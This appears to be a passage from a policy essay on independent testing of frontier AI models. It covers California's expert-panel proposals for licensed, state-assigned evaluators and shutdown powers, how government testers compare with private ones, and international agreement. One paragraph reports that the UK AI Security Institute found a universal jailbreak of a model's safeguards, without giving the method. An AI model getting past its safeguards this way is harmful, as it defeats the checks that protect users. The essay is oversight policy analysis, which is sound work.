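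Days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, to suggest stronger rules. The state published their report on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under its proposals, officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

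This would fill several gaps in the existing laws. Illinois requires one audit a year, and a developer could release several models in that time. California's panel wants evaluators to follow a model from training onwards, when they may catch a problem before anyone uses the finished product. The power to order a shutdown would also give an alarming finding a practical consequence, backing that Gujarat's auditors had and AI evaluators mostly lack.

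CalMatters reports that the panel wants evaluators to be licensed, and wants the state to be able to revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. The panel also asks the state to assign evaluators itself, so that companies no longer hire their own, but only as an option to consider. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Of the proposals in California, assignment by the state would do the most to relieve that pressure, and it is the closest to the change that worked in Gujarat.

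The panel also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. This could work against its other recommendations, because companies that bought more thorough audits would pay a larger surcharge. At 10 per cent, it would add $30,000 to a $300,000 audit and $100,000 to a $1 million one. A charge based on revenue would raise money without making thorough audits more expensive.

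None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsom will soon leave office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but his statement, as quoted by CalMatters, did not mention compulsory testing. The report covers only catastrophic risks, although it argues that a system of qualified evaluators would make it easier to check for other harms later.

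### Government testers or private evaluators?

A government could also test the models itself. In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a programme at the Department of Energy that would test the most powerful models before release. Developers would have had to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

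The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can attract strong technical staff but still lack the power it needs. In April 2026, its experts tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside tests confirmed this. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for it or follow its advice. So the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the repair.

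The institute had the expertise to find the flaw but could not require a second check. The EU's AI Office has more formal power, because the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A private evaluator can have these powers only if a law grants them.

Government testers don't need a developer's fees or repeat business, but they face other pressures. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly about to hire Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as its director. The Commerce Department changed its mind while he was joining and reportedly chose Chris Fall, the former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. The department may have had good reasons, but the episode shows how quickly an administration can change who leads its testing. In Utah, a Republican's bill to require published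 safety plans died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Governments also use the products they might have to judge. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's agencies have access to Anthropic's Claude tools. Transformer reported that the US National Security Agency was using one of Anthropic's models while the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A government could be tempted to be lenient with a useful supplier, or harsh with a company it was quarrelling with.

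Private evaluators are less exposed to a change of government, and several groups can examine the same model and disagree in public. Licensing would reduce this freedom. Under the FRONTIER Act, an administration hostile to AI regulation could license only undemanding evaluators, or look for reasons to revoke a strict one's licence. The bill provides for expert panels, but they could only advise on these decisions.

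It would be sensible for public officials to guarantee access, set the standard, assign the evaluators and recheck some of their work. Private evaluators would do most of the testing and keep the right to publish their conclusions, including any disagreement with the officials. Requiring the government to publish its reasons for granting or revoking a licence would make political favouritism easier to spot.

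### Agreement across borders

Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing Finland's foreign ministry. The idea therefore has support well beyond the US federal and California governments, but the statement does not require any developer to allow outside evaluation.

David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks mid-sized countries could get further by working with California, because together they might have enough economic influence to convince the largest companies to follow the statement's guidelines. O'Shaughnessy is more doubtful, and expects an international system to be very hard to build before the United States has a domestic one. California does offer a practical starting point, because SB 813 directs the state to accept, as far as practicable, work done elsewhere under substantially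 similar requirements. If other countries did the same, a developer would not have to repeat much the same audit in each country. But it could then choose the country with the most lenient evaluators, unless the countries also agreed on who may conduct audits and what those evaluators must publish.
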